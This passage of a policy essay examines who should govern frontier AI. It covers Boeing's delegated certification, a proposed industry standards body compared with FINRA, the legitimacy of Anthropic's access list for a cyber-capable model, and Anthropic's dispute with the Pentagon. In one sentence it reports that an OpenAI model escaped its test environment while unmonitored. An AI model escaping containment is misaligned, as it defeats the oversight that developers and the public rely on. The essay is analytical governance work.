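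- In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as part of an existing system, partly to avoid extra certification work. One of the authorised employees agreed to it.
- In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on training, although a jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

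The FAA was at fault too. In at least one case its managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, who wanted better protection for the cables that move the rudder. Defenders of delegation can also cite an expert committee, appointed by the transportation secretary in 2019, which thought the system basically sound and doubted that the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had done all the work itself. The committee may be right about the MAX if FAA engineers would have relied on the same incomplete information. But that argument is a weaker defence of letting a company choose and manage the people who decide what the regulator needs to know.

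Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information. The FAA must approve each member of a company's certification unit, and it must review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before delegating their certification. Managers who interfere with the unit's members can face civil penalties.

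The law did not remove the pressure entirely. In February 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing had made its unit more independent, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking used to decide layoffs. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had left out the bolts. That was a manufacturing failure, so the new rules on design approval would not have caught it, but it further weakened the case for trusting Boeing to inspect its own work. In 2019 the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In the summer of 2025 it renewed the company's wider authority for three years, and that September it began letting Boeing issue some of the certificates again, in alternate weeks.

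### From a federal plan to a private one

The AI proposals of 2026 put the government in charge from the start. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed an industry-funded regulator whose rules a federal agency could veto. Developers would declare before each major release that they had followed their own safety frameworks, and outside auditors would check their procedures every year. The audit reports would stay confidential, and companies could respond to problems before the reports were final. Confidentiality helps protect security details, and INPO also relied on it, but customers and the press would have no way of knowing that a company had failed.

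On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in his own name. Developers would at first voluntarily submit new models for testing about 30 days before release, though accounts differ on whether that was a minimum or a maximum. Testing could become compulsory once it had proved effective. The body could also coordinate an industry slowdown if the danger became serious enough (Los Angeles Times, *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design, for a body under the SEC.

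The federal version then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to reporting by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI rules, and that the White House told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

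OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would

- support outside testing of models before release;
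- set rules for how developers report safety incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the new authority should run tests itself or how it would share work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. Possible chief executives included Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached both, but 李 says they had not yet formally contacted some of the people on the list. The authority is not known to have launched by early December, and nearly all public information about its design still comes from unnamed sources who spoke in September.

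The same companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which identifies good practices, supports research and helps members share information. The new authority would be worth having only if it could do something the Forum can't, such as publicly refusing to certify a weak auditor. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and officials sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation.

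### How the planned authority compares with FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages that serve the public | Undecided; Meta and many open-weight developers probably outside at first |
| Control over rules | The SEC approves them and can change them | No government control |
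| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from the industry | Undisclosed |
| Funding | Mostly fees from members | Undisclosed; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
| Access to information | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Incident reports and outside tests; no known power to demand more |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a court | None known |

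The most important omission is a public body that can overrule the authority. Without the SEC, the main checks on NASD would have been private lawsuits and public embarrassment. These can be powerful, as when spreads suddenly narrowed in May 1994, but they could not have made NASD reorganise itself.

A regulator's power to demand information matters nearly as much, judging by the 737 MAX. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but that power was of little use when it did not know what MCAS could do. An AI authority that learns only of the incidents a developer chooses to report would be similarly uninformed and, unlike the FAA, would have no power to refuse certification. It should therefore probably be given access to internal records before an elaborate scale of fines.

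In NASD's early years, the discount brought dealers in, so compulsory membership mattered less than one might expect. The AI authority has no equivalent incentive yet. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from developers that meet the body's standards, once CAISI has approved those standards. This might work quite well on companies that want federal contracts, but it would do little about a foreign developer that gives its model away.

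FINRA has every feature in the table, yet its enforcement record is patchy. The FAA had far more formal power over Boeing than any AI body is likely to get soon. These features are better seen as minimum requirements than as a guarantee that self-regulation will work.

### Speed, expertise and pay

Supporters of an industry body have a good practical case. Models change within months, while a federal rule often takes years. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost around $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. An industry body could pay that and also afford the computing for large tests. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that members' fees do not depend on an annual vote in Congress. CAISI's difficulties support this case. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and some people in the industry doubt that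 it has enough money or expertise for the most capable models.

Thomas concedes that Congress could, in theory, give an ordinary regulator the same freedom to hire and raise money. But he argues that Congress has never done so, while it has repeatedly set up supervised industry bodies, including ones for the electricity grid and horse racing. This is a strong argument for the federal design he favours. It applies only partly to a private authority, which would have the engineers and the money but couldn't force a reluctant developer to let the engineers in.

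Thomas also wants each developer to appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the industry body before they could sign off on tests. Like actuaries and lawyers, licensed officers would have a professional reputation to protect outside their company. But the developer would still control their pay and promotion, which is the most important way they would resemble Boeing's authorised employees. They would need a direct line to the supervising agency and legal protection from retaliation. Ideally, someone outside the company would also have a say in whether they keep their jobs.

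### How an industry body becomes captured

An industry body is more exposed to capture than a government agency because it gets its money, much of its knowledge and many of its people from its members. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises the subtler concern that Google is helping to decide which problems count as serious by proposing a special regulator for national security risks and leaving most other harms to existing law.

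Thomas thinks good design can limit capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and appointing a new governor would require a majority in each group. A levy on companies that provide computing power would replace direct payments from developers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. But Google is both a developer and one of the largest sellers of computing power, so the levy would not fully separate the funders from the developers.

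He also expects developers to press for enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. This is plausible where a rule costs some companies more than others, since a developer that has already paid for strong security will want inspectors to visit a careless competitor. But that incentive disappears when every member benefits from lax enforcement, as on Nasdaq, where all dealers earned more from wide spreads and a trader who narrowed them could expect complaints. AI developers would probably police one another fairly well on protecting model weights, but they would be much less eager to enforce a testing rule that delayed every member's next release.

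### Antitrust and rules for rivals

The opposite worry is that the authority would be too strict with companies outside it. In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would draft them, who would have a say and who would benefit. Cohere competes with those laboratories, so it has its own reasons to object, but his questions are still good ones. A $5 million test, for example, would be a trivial expense for Google but might stop a small developer from releasing a model.

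Companies have misused safety standards to protect their own products before. In 1980 makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring learned that a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The safety concern was real, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes, but most of those who voted against the pipes had been recruited to protect steel. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law just because the association had followed its own rules.

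American antitrust law generally allows competitors to develop a shared test or publish security advice. Agreements to delay products, refuse to deal with a rival or exclude it without a fair hearing are much more suspect. Public supervision can protect some joint decisions by a securities regulator from antitrust claims, but three developers that privately agreed to hold back their best models for six months would have no such protection, even if their motives were good. Coordinating a slowdown, which Hassabis wants his proposed organization to be able to do, is therefore the function that most needs the government's involvement.

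A federally supervised body could also be unfair to outsiders. Under Thomas's design, foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote, and companies that deploy open-weight models would have no part in the body. He compares the foreign developers to foreign companies that list on American exchanges under rules they did not write. Denying foreign developers a vote seems reasonable for national security tests, since no government would show a rival state's companies how it checks models for hacking ability. Thomas would also have the supervising agency, not the members, decide which developers must join, because the members could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. The private authority reportedly plans to set that threshold itself.

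Legislation could settle much of this. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making any voluntary scheme compulsory. Thomas describes a quicker, partial remedy under the Defense Production Act, a law that helps the government direct industry for national defence. The president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The developers could then discuss a joint delay with much less legal risk. In exchange, they would have to accept some of the federal supervision that their September plan left out.

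## When private gatekeeping is legitimate

A standards body under federal supervision would have some claim to decide for companies that never joined it. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such backing when they choose who may use Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber. A writer in UN Today objected to the Mythos Preview access list because Anthropic had no government mandate and faced no international oversight. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the company acted wrongly, since people can act rightly without a mandate, as when someone pulls a stranger out of a river.

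### Being accepted and having the right to decide

In "Managing Legitimacy" (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by its society's standards. People may see an organisation this way because it serves their interests, because they think it does the right thing, or because they take it for granted.

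By this definition, Anthropic's control over Mythos Preview was fairly legitimate, though acceptance is weak evidence that a company has the right to decide for others. The chosen organisations got usage credits, and even the critic who called for robust regulation in Just Security was relieved that the company had held the model back. But people may accept a decision because they don't understand it or have no alternative, and the organisations best placed to complain about an access list are often hoping to get onto it.

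### What could give a company that right

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane wrote "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006) about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people everywhere although no world government or world electorate exists. They thought it unrealistic to demand full democracy from such bodies, and too lenient to settle for the consent of states, since many states are undemocratic. Under their standard, an institution should

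- have the continuing consent of democratic states;
- not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of basic human rights;
- provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, so that a feasible and clearly better alternative puts its legitimacy in doubt;
- live up to its own declared aims and procedures;
- give outsiders enough reliable information to check all this and to challenge it.

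No group of states created Anthropic, so the fit is imperfect. But the problem is much the same, because the company's decisions affect people in countries whose voters have no say over it.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better on reasons she already has by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a ship's captain who wants to reach the dock but doesn't know the sandbanks does better to obey the harbour pilot. Such authority varies with the person and the subject. A small software firm might do well to follow Anthropic's instructions on when to publish a flaw, while a national cyber agency might not. Authority of this kind doesn't depend on being elected, so Raz's account is the most favourable to expert companies. But it mainly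 explains when people should follow directives, and a gatekeeper that simply withholds a model isn't telling anyone what to do.

Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher, is much less favourable. *The Privatized State* (2020) is about governments that hire private firms to run prisons or welfare programmes. Drawing on Kant, she argues that people are not free if their rights depend on the private will of someone who was never authorised to act on everyone's behalf. Good intentions and competence don't fix this, and neither does a contract, because no contract can settle in advance every decision the firm will have to make. Her argument applies to Anthropic only if choosing which hospitals and banks get protection first is a public decision. That seems right when strangers' security depends on the choice, though it would be a stretch to call setting the price of a chatbot subscription a public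 decision.

Buchanan and Keohane's approach probably suits AI developers best, because it allows for institutions that are useful now even though nobody would have designed them. Cordelli's objection is still a good reason not to let such institutions become permanent.

### The maker may refuse to sell

The simplest defence of company gatekeeping has three premises:

1. Anthropic made the model and owns it.
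2. An owner may refuse to sell to anybody, for any lawful reason.
3. Restricting a model to chosen customers is just a refusal to sell.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a researcher who invents a treatment and sells it only on his own terms leaves nobody worse off, since without him there would be no treatment. Similarly, in the *Colgate* case of 1919, the US Supreme Court recognised a business's right to choose its customers as long as it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

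The third premise is the weak one. A model that finds software flaws can hurt people who have no access to it, whereas Nozick's treatment cannot hurt a patient who never gets it. If outsiders did get into Mythos Preview through a vendor, an organisation that Anthropic had turned away was in more danger than if Anthropic had never built the model. Approved customers may also learn about flaws in other people's software. Letting only some people use such a model gives them power over others, and a developer has no right to do that just because it owns the model.

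The ownership argument would also justify auctioning early access to the highest bidder, which few of its supporters would defend. Common law long required innkeepers and carriers to serve all comers, and in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of grain warehouses that farmers across a whole region relied on. Ownership therefore lets a developer legally refuse customers until legislators say otherwise, but it does not show that the developer chose fairly among them.

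### Somebody has to decide now

The argument from necessity doesn't depend on property:

1. A model that could do serious harm already exists.
2. Every option, including releasing it to everyone or to nobody, affects who is exposed to attack.
3. No public authority is able to make the decision in time.
4. When no authority can act, whoever is able to prevent serious harm may do so.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, would dispute the claim about public authority. In *Slippery slop*, she argues that AI executives talk as if they worked in a legal vacuum, although product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already cover them. She is right that existing law applies, but these laws mostly operate after somebody has been hurt, and Anthropic could not have relied on them in April to decide whether to give Mythos Preview to a bank in Lagos.

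A better objection is that the developer created the emergency. It should therefore help with the response, but it can't claim the right to run it. Anthropic could reply that a rival would have built something similar within months, and it would probably be right. But that suggests the emergency was predictable, in which case the company had time to ask governments and foreign security agencies beforehand how to share out access. Necessity is a good justification for an access list in its first few weeks, but the justification weakens steadily after that.

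### The company knows the model best

According to the argument from competence, a developer should decide how to handle the dangers of its model because it understands the model better than anyone else. In *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a member of the advisory board of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes that nuclear self-regulation worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than nothing. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* goes further and argues that nobody in government can work out which rules are possible, or should try.

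The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better should therefore have authority over others. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines answering an expert with "You might be right, but who made you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know exactly which operation a patient needs and still have to ask for consent.

The claim to superior knowledge is also only partly true. A developer knows its model, but it may know little about which foreign attackers are active or which power stations run old software. OpenAI was not even monitoring the model that escaped from its test environment in July. OpenAI says in its policy blueprint that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no company can replicate.

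Companies' expertise also depends partly on money. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. If a government paid for its own testers and computers, the argument from competence would weaken even if the companies didn't change. For now, this argument gives developers a strong claim to advise on access and run tests, but not to make the final decision.

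### A company may refuse to take part in a wrong

The argument from conscience is more modest, since the company decides only about its own conduct:

1. Nobody should have to take part in what they reasonably believe to be a grave wrong.
2. People who train, update and host a model take part in what its users do with it.
3. They may reasonably believe that some lawful uses are gravely wrong.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be morally responsible as a group if it has stable ways of forming judgements and acting on them. This counts against the objection that a company has no conscience. If people may blame a company for complicity, the company should presumably be allowed to avoid it.

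The more serious objection is to the power of a sole supplier, whose refusal effectively decides the matter for its customer as well, as when SpaceX would not extend Starlink to Crimea. Medicine offers a reasonable compromise, since many professional codes let a doctor decline to perform a procedure but forbid her to stop the patient from finding another doctor. By the same logic, a developer can most easily defend a refusal if it announces its limits before customers come to rely on the model, and if they can buy something similar elsewhere. A refusal in the middle of a military operation would be much harder to defend.

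### Six conditions

None of these arguments gives a company an unlimited right to decide for others. Together with the theories, they suggest what a gatekeeper owes the people affected.

| Condition | Why it follows | How a developer could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| A public purpose | Necessity covers preventing harm, not rewarding good customers | Name the harm and show that restricting access reduces it |
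| Published criteria | Outsiders can't challenge a decision if they don't know the rule | List the kinds of organisation that qualify |
| Reasons and appeal for those refused | The company knows its model but can easily misjudge an applicant | Give a short written reason and a second reviewer |
| Independent review | The company has a financial interest in the result | Let outsiders examine a sample of approvals and refusals |
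| A voice for affected people, including other countries | They live with a decision that nobody made in their name | Consult foreign cyber agencies and reserve places for them |
| An end once a competent public authority takes over | The claim that nobody else can act has then lapsed | Publish the date or event that ends the restriction |

An authority is competent in this sense if it has the legal power, knowledge and staff to decide, and would itself broadly meet the other conditions. Without that last requirement, a company would have to hand the decision to any official who asked.

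The conditions should be strict where a company has great power over people who can't go elsewhere, and looser where several rivals offer much the same model. A refusal of conscience also needs less justification than an access list, because the company isn't choosing among people who need protection. A company can meet these conditions fast enough for cyber security, though some critics will think even the looser version too slow. It can decide within a day and hear appeals afterwards, and it can publish who qualifies without revealing how it checks for impostors.

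### The Mythos Preview access list

Anthropic had a believable public purpose for restricting access to Mythos Preview, which was to get widely used software repaired early, and it gave up revenue to do so. It also published a criterion for access, which was that an organisation be responsible for building or maintaining critical software, but thousands of organisations that met this criterion did not get access.

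The other conditions were less well met. There is no sign that organisations left off the list got reasons or could appeal. The British government's testers measured what the model could do but did not review who received it. All the named launch partners were American. Anthropic loosened the restriction within months by releasing Fable 5 to the public, but the company chose the timing, and no public authority took over the decision.

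By Raz's test, restricting access is easier to justify for some of those left out than for others. A small hospital in Portugal mostly uses other companies' software, so it was probably better off waiting for their fixes than getting the model on the same day as attackers. A utility that runs control software written by its own engineers gained little protection from waiting, because nobody on the list was likely to search that code for flaws.

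Many countries have a computer emergency response team, and these teams already exchange confidential warnings. Anthropic could easily have offered a few of them places in Project Glasswing. They could then have nominated organisations such as the utility and told the company whom it had overlooked. Because this was feasible, Buchanan and Keohane's comparison with available alternatives counts against Anthropic's list. The list was still defensible as an emergency measure in April, because a general release would have been worse and a fair international process would have taken some weeks to arrange.

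### Keeping a cryptographic weakness secret

Secrecy makes the conditions harder to apply, because a developer that explains why it is hiding a weakness may give the weakness away. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that officials may sometimes hide the content of a decision, as long as the public can judge the decision to keep it secret. A developer could apply this principle by announcing that it has a serious finding, who else knows about it, and when it expects to publish.

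On 2 December, the NSA disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting encryption. This satisfied part of Thompson's requirement, because the public learned for the first time that there was a secret to judge. But neither the agency nor the companies said when they would publish the discoveries, and some American firms had private briefings while most users of the same encryption knew nothing.

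Secrecy most clearly serves the public while defenders are replacing a weak method and attackers don't know about the weakness. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws often set a deadline for publishing them. Google's Project Zero, for instance, normally publishes 90 days after telling the software's maker, which pressures the maker to fix the flaw quickly. Changing the encryption in banks and satellites takes years, so 90 days would often be too short. But if a weakness is kept secret indefinitely, outsiders can't press for a repair.

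It also matters who knows the secret. The NSA has the expertise to take over such a decision, but it also breaks foreign codes, so a developer that tells only the NSA can't be sure that secrecy is still protecting the public. It would be better to also tell NIST and at least one foreign agency whose job is mainly defensive, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. It isn't publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenAI told any foreign government. Secrecy could meet most of the conditions if several defensive agencies were told and the decision were reviewed every few months, but it would fail most of them if a company shared the secret only with its own country's intelligence agencies and kept it indefinitely.

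### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic restricted how a customer could use Claude rather than who could buy it. The dispute was over a $200 million contract to supply AI for classified systems, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026), in *US judge rules Trump administration’s blacklisting of Anthropic illegal*. Anthropic let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, as RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

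Most of the dates below come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses; President Trump soon tells federal agencies to stop using its products |
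| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic files two lawsuits |
| 27 August | Judge Rita Lin in California strikes down one designation |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
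| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

The courts could reach opposite results because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Lin considered a defence statute that covers sabotage by an "adversary". She found that the government had no real basis for thinking Anthropic would sabotage its model and had acted to punish the company for criticising the government. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that the government's whole technical case was a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin also pointed out that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its technology.

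The appeals court considered a 2018 procurement security law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in his view it manipulates what Claude does, even if its intentions are noble. The majority also found that the Department of War had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges resolved ambiguity in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

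Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate", in a list with words like "sabotage", meant something deceptive, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. Her reading seems better, because on the majority's view a maker that openly fits a speed limiter to an army lorry would also be manipulating its function. Anthropic likewise complains in its petition of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

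The appeals court's ruling leaves the exclusion in force for the department's own systems and for contractors' work for it. The full court is not known to have decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians support a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. A think tank aligned with Trump has filed on the other side.

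The legal question is narrower than the question of who had the right to decide. The department's best argument is that officers who answer to an elected president should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that software that might refuse mid-operation could get people killed. The department had some grounds for concern. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. The company cannot switch off a model that the military has already installed, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military will want new versions.

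That is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, as Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to say that Anthropic had usurped the government's role. The argument from conscience is strong in this case. Anthropic published two limits, stated them before the deadline and accepted the loss of the contract. It also could not stop the department from seeking the same service elsewhere, because OpenAI, Google and xAI had contracts with the department too.

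Anthropic's limits would work less well as a general policy for military AI. The limit on surveillance protects Americans but not other people the American government might watch, and no independent body decides what counts as "mass" surveillance. A company that claimed to settle these questions for the armed forces would fail several of the conditions for legitimacy. Anthropic needed to meet fewer of them because it was declining to supply a service, and Congress can still permit or ban that service, whoever supplies it.

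Michael's statements have also made the dispute harder to follow. On 20 November, he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That conflicts with the account of permitted uses after the September ruling. He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", although CNBC had reported that the military relied on it during the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

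### Whether state control would be better

One great advantage of public power is that people can challenge it in court, as Anthropic did. Within weeks of the government's decision, a judge temporarily blocked part of it, and she later examined the officials' emails and ordered a remedy. A hospital that Anthropic leaves off an access list has no comparable recourse. Voters can also remove a government, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic.

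The American government has often met the conditions no better than the companies. In June, it shut every foreigner out of Anthropic's newest models without publishing its criteria. Third Way, which argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, complains that officials did not explain why they lifted the restrictions either, and asks whether they were predisposed to punish Anthropic. Hatheway doubts that a review run by intelligence agencies and influenced by the industry would be any better than leaving decisions to a few executives. It might be worse for people in other countries, because an American agency answers only to Americans, while a company at least wants foreign customers.

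Full nationalisation would give the state even more control. The Cairo Review expects state direction of private developers to grow in stages, with formal seizure becoming a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis struck. Heavy military dependence on the models or a Chinese breakthrough could trigger tighter control. Some US politicians have already hinted at interest. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill refers to "potential nationalization", and President Trump has talked about public stakes in the leading developers, after his administration took one in the chip maker Intel.

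A president probably could not nationalise a frontier AI developer alone. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. With that authority, nationalisation would answer Cordelli's objection for Americans, because public officials would make the decisions under public law. It would not by itself satisfy the condition of independent review. The NSA reportedly uses Mythos to search for weaknesses in Chinese networks, so a state that owned the model would decide who could use it while being one of its most interested users.

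Nuclear power is also a useful precedent. In 1946 Congress gave a new Atomic Energy Commission control over nuclear materials and technology. The commission later had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics thought it often put promotion first. Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. A nationalised AI laboratory would need a similar separation from the start, and probably a court able to hear appeals quickly.

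State ownership could also make the laboratory worse at its work. The Cairo Review argues that even China, which can compel companies far more easily, has reason not to nationalise its laboratories, because a laboratory that loses its best researchers and reports mainly to officials may fall behind. Nationalisation is therefore hard to justify while regulation could give the public most of the same control. The case for it would be stronger if a developer held something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon and no regulator could keep it secure.

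### Public rules without public ownership

OpenAI itself writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI properly and, once CAISI is ready, to require it to evaluate the most capable models before public release. Companies would have to publish the findings and explain how they had responded.

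Under the same plan, CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would keep that decision, and could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI isn't contradicting itself, since a government can set rules and leave companies to apply them. But its plan would meet the conditions on published criteria and independent review much better than the one on handing over to a public authority. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, concludes that the industry likes regulation as long as it has designed the rules itself. That is a little unfair to this plan, which would create real duties but leave the most valuable decision with the developer.

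Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, wants the public to have more control. He argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) for ensuring that developers' decisions serve the public interest. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the companies that signed the Accord can still define the scope of their own oversight. He and Blair Levin start from the common-law duty to anticipate and reduce the harm that one's product may cause in the Brookings essay *With AI we need both competition and safety*. They want the government to oversee safety standards without dictating practices. Another Brookings essay, *The empty national AI policy framework*, calls for an expert federal agency to set expectations of conduct, with remedies when companies violate them.

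This is a good answer to the argument from competence, because engineers at the companies can still supply the technical knowledge while an agency decides how much risk the public should bear. The agency would need enough of its own experts to notice when the companies were wrong, and CAISI doesn't clearly have them yet. The agency would also be American, so other countries would need some formal way to be heard.

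Most of these proposals are about dangerous releases. Just Security's proposal would let a regulator pause a model when its developer wants to make it broadly available. That power would not have helped in April, when Anthropic was already holding Mythos Preview back and the open question was who should get early access. Congress could separately require any developer that restricts a dangerous model to publish its criteria, give reasons for refusals and let an outside reviewer see who was accepted and who was refused. A small agency could enforce this rule because it would not first have to assess how dangerous the model was.
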